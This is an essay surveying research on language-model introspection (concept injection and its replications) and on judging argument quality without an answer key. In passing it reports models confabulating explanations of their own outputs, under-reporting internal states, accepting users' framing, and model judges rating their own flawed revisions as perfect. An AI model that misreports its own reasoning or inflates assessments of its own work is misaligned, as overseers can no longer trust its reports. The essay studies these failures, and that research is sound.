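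Young's method works because he knew that a hint had changed the answer. But the hint is part of the text, so a model could in principle mention it just by rereading the question. To test whether a model can report on its own internal state, an experimenter has to control that state without leaving any trace in the text.

In the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used a technique called concept injection. To get the pattern for a word, he recorded Claude's internal activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average activity for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activity and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials he added a word's pattern while the model processed the question and wrote its reply, and on others he added nothing.

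The question was the same whether or not a concept had been injected, so the model could not infer the answer from the prompt. Lindsey knew on every trial whether there was an injected concept and which one it was, so he could check the model's report against the truth. To succeed, the model had to detect the injection before it had written anything related to the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text, for example after writing about bread.

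The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable strength and place of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models Lindsey tested claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, so a correct detection was at least six or seven times as likely as a false alarm. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the models missed most of the injections.

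When Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, the models did not say yes more often, which suggests that the injection had not simply made them more inclined to say yes. Versions that had not been through post-training raised many false alarms, and none of them identified injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. This limited ability to report reliably therefore seems to depend partly on how developers train the assistant.

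A second experiment comes closer to a model reflecting on an earlier answer. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It claimed the word as its own more often if he had injected the concept of bread before the forced reply, but not if he injected it only afterward. So when the model judged whether it had intended the word, it used its internal activity from before the reply, not just the transcript.

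The model then made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although its report that it had intended the word depended on a real internal state. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, often give confident but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. So when a model is prompted to reflect on itself, one accurate detail in its account doesn't show that the rest is accurate.

### What the replications added

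Outside researchers can't inject concepts into Claude, but they can repeat the experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models detected many injections, and neither reported one in the control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" and "dog" were common guesses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes this as evidence that separate mechanisms detect an injection and identify it. A model may detect something odd and then guess what it is.

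The results also depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama-70B a background document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while similar information helped a Qwen model. The paper also cites a finding that removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. Some models may therefore be able to detect far more than they normally report, perhaps because they were trained to deny having inner states.

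*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the most serious objection. In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone has altered my activity" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept but nobody injected anything. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference.

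Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded some threshold, and would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They count a model as introspecting only if it has a separate representation of its own state.

The detections still have some value despite their objection. If introspection only means a report that depends causally on the internal state it describes, then "something is unusual" can qualify, and Lindsey's experiments support that much. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) set a far higher standard, requiring a system to be able to simulate its own operations, and credit current models only with "quasi-introspection". People would also fail that standard, since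 nobody can simulate their own brain.

A bigger gap lies between detecting an injection and explaining an answer. The injected pattern is strong, artificial and about a single word. None of these experiments tested whether a model can report how it weighed considerations over several sentences, which is what a reflection like "I treated the promise as a transaction" describes.

### Reports of experience with nothing to check them against

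Some reflections go beyond the model's reasoning and describe what it is like to be the model. Models from three companies produced such descriptions when told to "focus on any focus itself". *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* states that these descriptions are not direct evidence of consciousness, but treats self-reference as a reliable way to produce them.

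The main objection is that the reports in this experiment can't be checked. Lindsey could compare a report with the word he had injected, but nobody has an independent measure of a model's experience. The researchers controlled the prompt, so they could show that it caused the reports, but not that the reports were true. The style of the reports adds little evidence that they are true, since the wording of the prompt encouraged that style.

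The paper offers two further kinds of evidence. First, different companies' models gave similar descriptions. They may have been describing a similar state, but, as with bliss, shared training text could also explain the similarity. Second, the reports depend on particular mechanisms inside the models. But any output has internal causes, even a line written for a fictional character, so this dependence doesn't show that the reports describe those mechanisms.

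One basic test of a model's self-descriptions is whether they stay consistent when a question is repeated. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, Prestes asked five small open models 21 questions about topics such as identity, memory and consciousness, repeating each question in separate sessions and at three levels of randomness, for 3,150 answers in all. Human raters judged how consistent some pairs of answers were. The apparent stability of the answers was fragile, and more randomness generally made them less coherent. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and could write only 100 tokens per answer, so larger ones may well be steadier. But even a steady description could be false or merely memorised. A model can reliably call itself a language model because it learned that sentence in training, without using any information about its internal state.

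### Whether more rounds would make self-reports more accurate

None of these experiments had a model report on a known internal state, reflect on its report for several rounds, and report again. The nearest evidence gives little reason to expect an improvement. Lindsey asked models to name an injected word while they were reading an unrelated sentence, and told them to answer immediately. He mentions that the Opus models did substantially worse without that instruction. This was an informal observation on one task, but it counts against the idea that models report their internal states more accurately the longer they reflect. So does Llama-70B's decline after reading about introspection.

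Models trained specifically to notice injections have done better. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes such models, which detected concepts absent from their training with high accuracy and no false alarms on ordinary control trials. Developers can train a model this way, but a user can't do so by typing "look deeper".

Each round of reflection adds text in which the model describes itself, and the model can base its next report on that text instead of on its internal state. By the tenth round, a model might give a detailed and consistent account of its reasoning simply because it has read nine earlier versions.

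An experiment could test whether repeated reflection gives a model better access to its own state. A researcher would inject a concept on half the trials, ask the model for a report, and then ask it several times to reflect on that report, without revealing whether it was right. She would record detections and false alarms after each round. A second copy of the model, with nothing injected, would read the same transcript and make its own guess. If only the first copy improved from round to round, reflection would have given it better access. If both improved equally, the first copy would only have been learning from what it had written.

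## What counts as progress on philosophical questions with no answer key

A reflection can misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still produce a better argument. On a maths problem, an answer key shows whether the argument improved. The question about the promise has no key, so progress on it must mean something other than replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Philosophers faced this difficulty long before language models, because they had no answer key either.

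### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of what philosophical reflection should achieve. Nelson Goodman described the idea in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he argued that rules of reasoning and particular inferences justify each other. We change a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we will not give up. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is calm and informed and has nothing to gain, and looks for principles that explain them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until they fit together.

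Suppose the user believes that breaking a promise to her dead friend by burying her to save money would wrong the friend, and also that we can wrong only the living. She cannot keep both beliefs as they stand. She could amend the principle to say that we can wrong people by defeating wishes they had while alive. Or she could keep the principle and say that the burial is wrong only because living people count on others to respect their last wishes. But then, if nobody else knew about the promise, she would have to allow breaking it, because that would upset no living person's plans. If she can't accept that, she has a reason to amend the principle.

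A round of reflection can therefore make progress without an answer key by exposing a conflict and finding a case that tests possible ways to resolve it. The first reflection in the invented exchange did some of this. The second made the answer look more unified, but only by leaving out the doubt about secret promises. A reflective equilibrium resembles a fixed point because further reflection changes nothing. But a text can also stop changing because the model has stopped checking for conflicts.

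The standard objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be false. Richard Brandt complained that the method might only rearrange our prejudices. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people still accept the gambler's fallacy after thinking it over, and on Goodman's account that would make their inference justified. Probabilities give a simple version of the problem. Someone might think it 60 per cent likely that we can wrong the dead, but 70 per cent likely that we can wrong the dead and that promises to them bind us. She has made a mistake, since two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. She can make her beliefs coherent by raising the first number or lowering the second, but there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one change to the other.

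Defenders reply that the method does not start from arbitrary beliefs, because considered judgements already have some credibility, much as observations do in science. Norman Daniels argued for a wide equilibrium, which must also fit rival moral theories and independently supported background theories about people and societies. T. M. Scanlon saw no real alternative, since anyone proposing a better method must rely on judgements about which methods to trust. Rawls wanted principles that people could justify to one another, and left open whether those principles were true in some deeper sense.

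Some of these replies are weaker when a model reflects alone. Daniels relied on background theories that had independent support, but a model's judgements, principles and background theories all come from the same weights, so their agreement is less impressive. Scanlon's point still holds, because whoever assesses the model's argument has to use her own judgement.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

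A person can often judge an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test models. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much overall good as possible, and says she is discussing only finite cases. If Bob objects that utilitarianism breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite, its supporters and critics should agree that his objection is nearly irrelevant, even though nobody can say whether utilitarianism is true.

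The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people rated them, though Cooper alone rated all but five. They gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how badly the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false |
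| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | what share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | how much of it adds nothing to any argument |
| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position says that X and Y are each 50 per cent likely, independently, and that either would establish Z. Z is then 75 per cent likely. If a critic disproves X, Z falls to 50 per cent, a third less, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about one third. If the critic only makes X half as likely, the strength is 0.5 and the critique refutes about one sixth of the position.

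Prose that merely sounds critical scores poorly under the rubric. Raters give a strength of zero to an objection that says only that a position does not justify its claims. A remark that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critic says which ones and why they matter. Naming a particular unjustified claim earns a little credit, or more if the claim is obviously suspect. Giving a reason to think the claim is false usually earns much more.

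By that standard, the first reflection about the promise was good but not excellent. It attacked a central premise, that the dead can hold claims, but gave no reason to doubt it. Its point about secret promises was stronger because it described a case the replacement reason could not cover. Raters would probably count "the fabric of fidelity" as dead weight.

To test whether people could apply the rubric consistently, four to six raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements. They were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. On one critique, raters who held opposite views about the conclusion came to agree closely about the critique's strength.

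One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of the claim that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom because only interference by others can. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second person unfree. Ratings of the critique's strength ran from 0.30 to 0.83 because some raters found the comparison much more compelling than others did, and an appeal to intuition is hard to score separately from its conclusion.

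The same exercise produced a rare measurement of a person reflecting on conceptual questions. Cooper rechecked most of her scores before seeing anyone else's, and her scores' average distance from the group's final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could compare her scores with model judgements, but felt that these added little to the rechecking itself. Her final scores also counted towards the group's average, which made a fall more likely. Even so, a second look seems to have improved her judgement with hardly any new information, so reflection can be useful without an answer key.

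Raters can agree and still be wrong, so the coherence objection applies to groups as well as to individuals. All six raters had worked on the project or helped with it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers from another tradition might agree just as closely on different scores.

### Aunt Dahlia and the devastating critique

One position in the dataset concerns a problem usually credited to David Hume, who doubted that anyone could derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. It offers a counterexample whose characters have names from P. G. Wodehouse's novels:

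1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look like plain descriptions, one of a person's belief and the other of how reliable her beliefs are.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 both for strength and overall, and called it "focused" and "devastating". Three experts gave it between 0 and 0.1 for strength and between 0 and 0.05 overall.

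The experts were right, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Opus 4 wrote that the premise "describes a belief", a fact that defeats the critique, but did not use it and went on to write that the premise "smuggles in normative content".

A better critique targets the second premise, that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. If this includes her moral beliefs, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, so the premise is a moral claim even though it looks like a report on her accuracy. The same three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

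The good and bad critiques open with nearly the same sentence, and the experts rated both as clear. If a model had produced the bad one while reflecting on the argument, a reader might well have counted it as insight. Cooper and colleagues consider this a typical error, in which the model reached a verdict without much thought. Examples in the prompt could get models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some but not all of these errors.

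### Longer thinking and newer models

If the trouble is too little thought, more thinking should help. Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it replies. They measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the opposite order from Cooper, and weighted each mistake by the gap between her scores. Reversing critiques that she had scored 0.45 and 0.43 counts as an error of only 0.02, but preferring the bad Aunt Dahlia critique to the good one counts as an error of 1. Random ratings gave an average error of 0.173.

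The table shows the six comparisons in which the same model ran with the setting on and off. Lower is better, and the margins of error were about 0.02.

| Model | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
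| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The two columns have the same average, 0.109, but newer models did much better than older ones (lower scores are better). Claude 3 Opus scored 0.148 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 scored 0.152 and GPT-5 scored 0.080.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. That may be right, but models built to reason at length, such as GPT-5 and o3, were among the best judges. We can't tell how much reasoning helped these models, because there were no versions without extended thinking to compare them with.

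The comparison is also weaker evidence about reflection than it might seem. With the setting off, a model could still write out an analysis before rating a critique, so the test measured only the effect of additional reasoning. It covered models from 2025, and they judged other people's critiques instead of improving their own arguments. Each model also reasoned once at length instead of over several rounds. A model that doesn't improve its verdict by thinking longer might still improve it after seeing it written down, as Cooper did when she rechecked her ratings.

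In August 2026 the same researchers published results for newer models on a larger dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests, with the argument ratings counting for 60 per cent of the index. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score for that part is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

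The second part, worth 20 per cent, tests coherence by checking whether probabilities or preferences from separate copies of a model are consistent, for example whether P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as a sign that we should not trust the model on those questions. This is a sound use of coherence because it doesn't treat consistent answers as true. A model that gave every claim a probability of zero would still satisfy P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

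The remaining 20 per cent comes from 407 decision theory questions with checkable answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right. Epoch AI leaves questions about a model's attitudes out of the score because they have no agreed answers. One example is what the model recommends in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice.

An ideal model would therefore score about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so any claim about what models cannot do here may soon be out of date. Because every model ran at maximum effort, the newer results do not show whether thinking longer has begun to help.

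### Training on arguments the model judges best

If a model can tell good arguments from bad ones, rewarding it for the good ones might improve its moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this in October 2026 by training Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. Nobody asked the model to revise an answer, so the results show what can happen when a model's own judgement is the standard, but not what happens when a user asks a model to reflect.

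The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each, a program checked a logical summary of the situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. It confirmed that the person could fulfil either duty in that situation but never both:

P and D₁ is possible; P and D₂ is possible; P and D₁ and D₂ is impossible.

The check shows that the dilemma is real, but not which duty matters more. Only the model's own preferences settled that.

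The model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and wrote eight answers each time. It then compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and judged which was better argued. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers estimated the strength s of each answer from the formula

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν × e^(sⱼ))

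where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The reward was an answer's strength, less a penalty if it was longer than the average of its group.

Before relying on these judgements, the researchers tested the model on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When the model preferred the same argument in both orders of presentation, it agreed with people 78.5 per cent of the time. Its judgements therefore tracked argument quality at the start of training, at least as ordinary readers see it. The table gives the model's percentage scores on three outside tests.

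| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with both narrators of the same conflict | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more consistent and direct, but not a better judge by these measures. It was as sycophantic as before. It also accepted users' framing more often, and rescoring the same replies with a larger model confirmed this increase.

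During the second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" much more often, "thus" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured words such as "must" more strongly than any other feature. Much of the increase in these words came from longer answers, but some remained after allowing for length. The penalty did not stop the answers growing, because it compared each answer only with others from the same group, and all eight could grow together. The model's register was much the same for every ethical framework. Its use of Kantian vocabulary even declined when it argued as a Kantian, which suggests that it had learned to sound decided rather than learned a moral theory.

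This is close to stylistic escalation, though it came from training instead of rounds of prompting. Nobody asked people to assess the trained model's arguments, so the arguments may have improved in ways that the tests missed. Choosing the accepted moral of a fable is only loosely related to judging a dilemma, and three points is a small drop. Two variants of the training reproduced the main pattern, but the researchers trained each version only once and used a single small model.

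Consistency is still worth having. A verdict that depends on which option comes first is defective whatever the right answer is, so halving such flips is an improvement. But the gain was narrow. When the trained model went back to judging people's arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. Their results for prompting fit this explanation. When they put four suitable examples in the untrained model's prompt, flips fell to 2.1 per cent and the model sided with both narrators much less often, in 26.8 per cent of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases, far more often than after any of the training. A user who asks a model to be decisive about the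 promise may therefore get a firm answer that never questions how she described it.

### Defending a verdict under questioning

Another way to test an argument without an answer key is to question it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. After each verdict, a model judge identified the kind of argument in the reply and asked questions suited to that kind. For an argument from consequences, for example, it might ask how likely those consequences are. The model being tested then answered, and two model judges graded whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

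Most of the defences held up. The judges found at least one failed criterion in 18.2 per cent of their gradings, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of those. The judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed. That is well above chance, though two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would still agree about 70 per cent of the time.

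Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "could" and more open self-doubt. The models rarely contradicted themselves outright. More often, they weakened a claim when challenged but did not withdraw it.

Whether a model is wrong to narrow its claim depends on the challenge. Henselmans and colleagues draw on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who thought it legitimate in ethical argument to change one's position in response to a new consideration. With Erik Krabbe, Walton also argued that dialogue becomes pointless if a person keeps evading commitment, or never retracts anything however strong the objection. The grading could detect that a model had narrowed its claim, but not whether it was right to do so. If a judge asks, "What if nobody else knew about the promise?", a model that becomes less sure should not lose marks for it. Claude Sonnet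 4.6 failed on at least one criterion in 54.8 per cent of gradings and GPT-5.4 in 1 per cent, but some of that difference may reflect how willing each model was to concede.

A model's successful defence of a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right, unless the model would do worse at defending the opposite verdict. Henselmans and colleagues claim only that their method catches plainly bad defences, those that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. It can do that even when nobody knows the right verdict.

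They also compared the reasoning before a verdict with the justification after it. For every model whose reasoning they could read, the two used different kinds of argument on at least one dilemma in five. Arguments from consequences were more common in the justification, even when the model had reasoned from values. Some of these differences may be labelling errors, since one model judge assigned all the labels. But the models could usually defend the earlier reasoning slightly better, so a user who sees only the polished justification may miss the better argument.

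### Judging research proposals

Researchers face a similar problem when they choose between projects, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals and tested whether models preferred the same ones. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77 per cent.

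Fable 5 had the best score of the many models tested, matching 55 of the 92 labels, or 60 per cent. Guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, so with this many models, luck could explain the best score. Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent tasks. So far, the test gives little evidence that models' judgements match the researchers'.

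The human figure also needs care, because estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent before any discussion. It rose to 68 per cent after the researchers had talked through their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77 per cent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Some early disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, which a second reader is well placed to catch.

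A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side could form a considered opinion. By this reader's estimate, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used very little text and could not search the web. More time or several rounds of reflection might raise the models' scores, but the published results don't test this.

Models do far better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models research problems on which they could design an experiment, see the result and design another. Claude Opus 5.5 chose so well that it matched the best human experts' score with less than half the computation they used. The models and tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the results aren't directly comparable. But an experimental result is an external check, and a model has no such check when it compares two untested proposals or reflects on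 a promise to the dead.

### Objections for a person to assess

Optimists about reflection can accept all of this. They think the model should raise objections and point out hidden premises and inconsistencies, and a person should decide which ones matter. Cooper and colleagues similarly assume that arguments help people make decisions, though researchers can test that most directly on questions with known answers.

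This division of labour works well when an objection is easier to assess than to think of. Most people can follow an explanation of the trouble with Aunt Dahlia's second premise, though few would spot it unaided. The model only has to produce a good objection among the others. It doesn't have to understand the objection, rate it highly or report its own reasoning accurately.

Repeated rounds may be better used to collect objections than to revise an answer. In revision, a bad change can overwrite a good passage. If the user instead asks for further objections and keeps the old ones, a poor third round wastes some of her time but removes nothing. The danger is then that she will choose badly among the objections.

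Those choices take effort. Raters in Cooper and colleagues' project took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique, and the average critique scored just over 0.3 overall. If a model offers ten objections and two are good, a careful user might spend well over an hour finding them, and she could still accept a bad one, as Opus 4 did. She might also take a long list as proof that nothing is missing, though a model that works within her framing is likely to omit the objection that she has asked the wrong question.

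The second reflection mentions, but does not develop, the thought that the dead cannot release us from a promise. Her part includes testing whether this makes promises to the dead more binding. She can imagine a friend who is alive but unreachable on a long voyage, and so cannot release her either. If her promise to that friend seems no more binding than usual, the impossibility of release is not what makes promises to the dead special.

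## How to tell a better argument from a better-sounding one

The prose of a reflection can mislead a user about which objections to keep and which to drop. Readers respond to a reflection's length, tone and structure as well as to its reasons, and so do the language models that researchers use as judges when there are too many answers for people to read. A fair test of reflection on open-ended questions therefore has to separate the argument from its presentation.

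### What sways a model judge

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The models chose the longer answer 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the people. A longer answer may be better, so only the difference between models and people suggests a bias. On overall quality, that difference disappeared when the answers were of similar length and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. A reflection can easily double in length over several rounds, so a model judge may prefer the later version partly because it is longer.

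*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded correct answers with redundant sentences. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the padding, but all five of their judges from 2026 penalised it. Answer order also had little effect on the newer judges, with a swap changing at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5.

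Tone still strongly affects judges' verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer to a sum gave the total and added "for crying out loud". These rewrites changed 29 to 38 of 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges, mostly against the better answer. Some of those verdicts may be reasonable, because an angry rewrite can also be less clear.

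A confident tone seems less likely to mislead a judge model that has the relevant facts. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers in which the wrong one sounded certain and the right one hesitant. The models still picked the right answer 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But the study did not test questions such as whether the dead can be wronged, for which a model has no stored fact to rely on.

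Invented citations misled the models more than confidence did. When the wrong answers included them, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 79 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 only 51 per cent. Lukassen and colleagues found instead that invented citations made judges less likely to favour an answer. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues worked their citations into the text, while Lukassen and colleagues added theirs in brackets at the end, and some of those were odd, such as a remark by Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest.

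Yin and colleagues also told each judge which bias they had planted, then asked it to look for that bias in its own verdict and reconsider. This improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, although naming the bias helped the judges. With invented citations, reflection worked less well than a warning before the verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes by reflecting and 62 with the warning. When it reflected, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

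*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing substance against style. The researchers had a model rewrite each of 600 research ideas. Some versions only sounded grander or more confident, while others lost their supporting detail or gained a logical flaw. Model judges gave the version with more substance a higher score in only 50.4 per cent of comparisons, and in 55.4 per cent when the weaker version also had the more impressive style. The study counted equal scores as failures, so these figures don't mean the judges were guessing. When a separate model first described each text's style to the judge, the figures rose to 75.9 and 89.9 per cent.

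Model judges respond to content. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two copies of a model argued a legal case against each other, and only one received a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won slightly more often in all eight sets of trials. Model judges may also respond to structure, which *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) suggests as one reason they scored GPT-4.1's debate speeches highly.

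Adding more judges does not reliably help. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and that a majority vote among them did no better than the best one alone. When all five agreed with one another but not with the annotator, they had usually picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. The judges' explanations were no safeguard either, because the judges explained their mistakes coherently. When a verdict was wrong, human readers could tell from the explanation alone what the verdict was 87 per cent of the time.

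### Models that grade their own writing

A revision loop often has the same model write the text and decide whether it has improved. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied this with six models of the time, over as many as ten rounds. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own text and the text's true score:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

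Translations from Yoruba were scored on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 was perfect, and a human rater supplied the true scores for a sample. Between the first draft and the tenth round, GPT-4's bias toward its own translations grew from 8.06 to 14.6, and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The rater saw no measurable improvement in the translations, though by an automatic measure they had become more fluent and easier to understand.

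One sentence said that four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and ended the sentence with "he added". Over the next two rounds it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but did not correct the rats or the reversed claim about diabetes. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

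Part of the growth in bias comes from the procedure. Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the last version, so the model's scores could rise but not fall. A revision that the model overrated by chance was therefore more likely to be accepted. But many loops used in practice also keep the version the model scores highest, and would inflate its scores in the same way.

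In the closest recent counterpart, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model that judged its own arguments, and it came to sound more prescriptive without judging moral questions better. Without the penalty the researchers applied for length, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its group would also have received about 0.3 standard deviations more reward. Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues showed Gemini ten abstracts that GPT-5.5 had revised under instructions to keep every claim the same, Gemini preferred the tenth revision of every one.

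It is less clear whether models favour writing because it is their own. Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve cases where a judge assessed answers from its own model family. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured the other answer and 3 favoured neither. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent favouritism to judges' uncertainty. Once it allowed for this, the preference almost disappeared on a set of maths problems but remained for most models on multiple-choice exams. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant preference once it controlled for quality.

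A model that writes well should rank its own answers highly, so researchers have to separate favouritism from merit. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this by having several judges rank the same answer:

D = (average rank from other models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If other models rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, D, the difference between those ranks, is 2. The quality of the answer cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. Because the results are mixed, it is a sensible precaution to use models from other developers as judges, and people as well.

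### What sways a human reader

People can find meaningless sentences profound. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants gave grammatical sentences built from randomly chosen buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", an average rating of about 2.6 on a five-point scale, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". Participants who rated these sentences higher also tended to rely more on intuition. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since asking how profound a sentence is suggests that it might be, but a user who has just asked a model to go deeper has much the same reason to expect depth.

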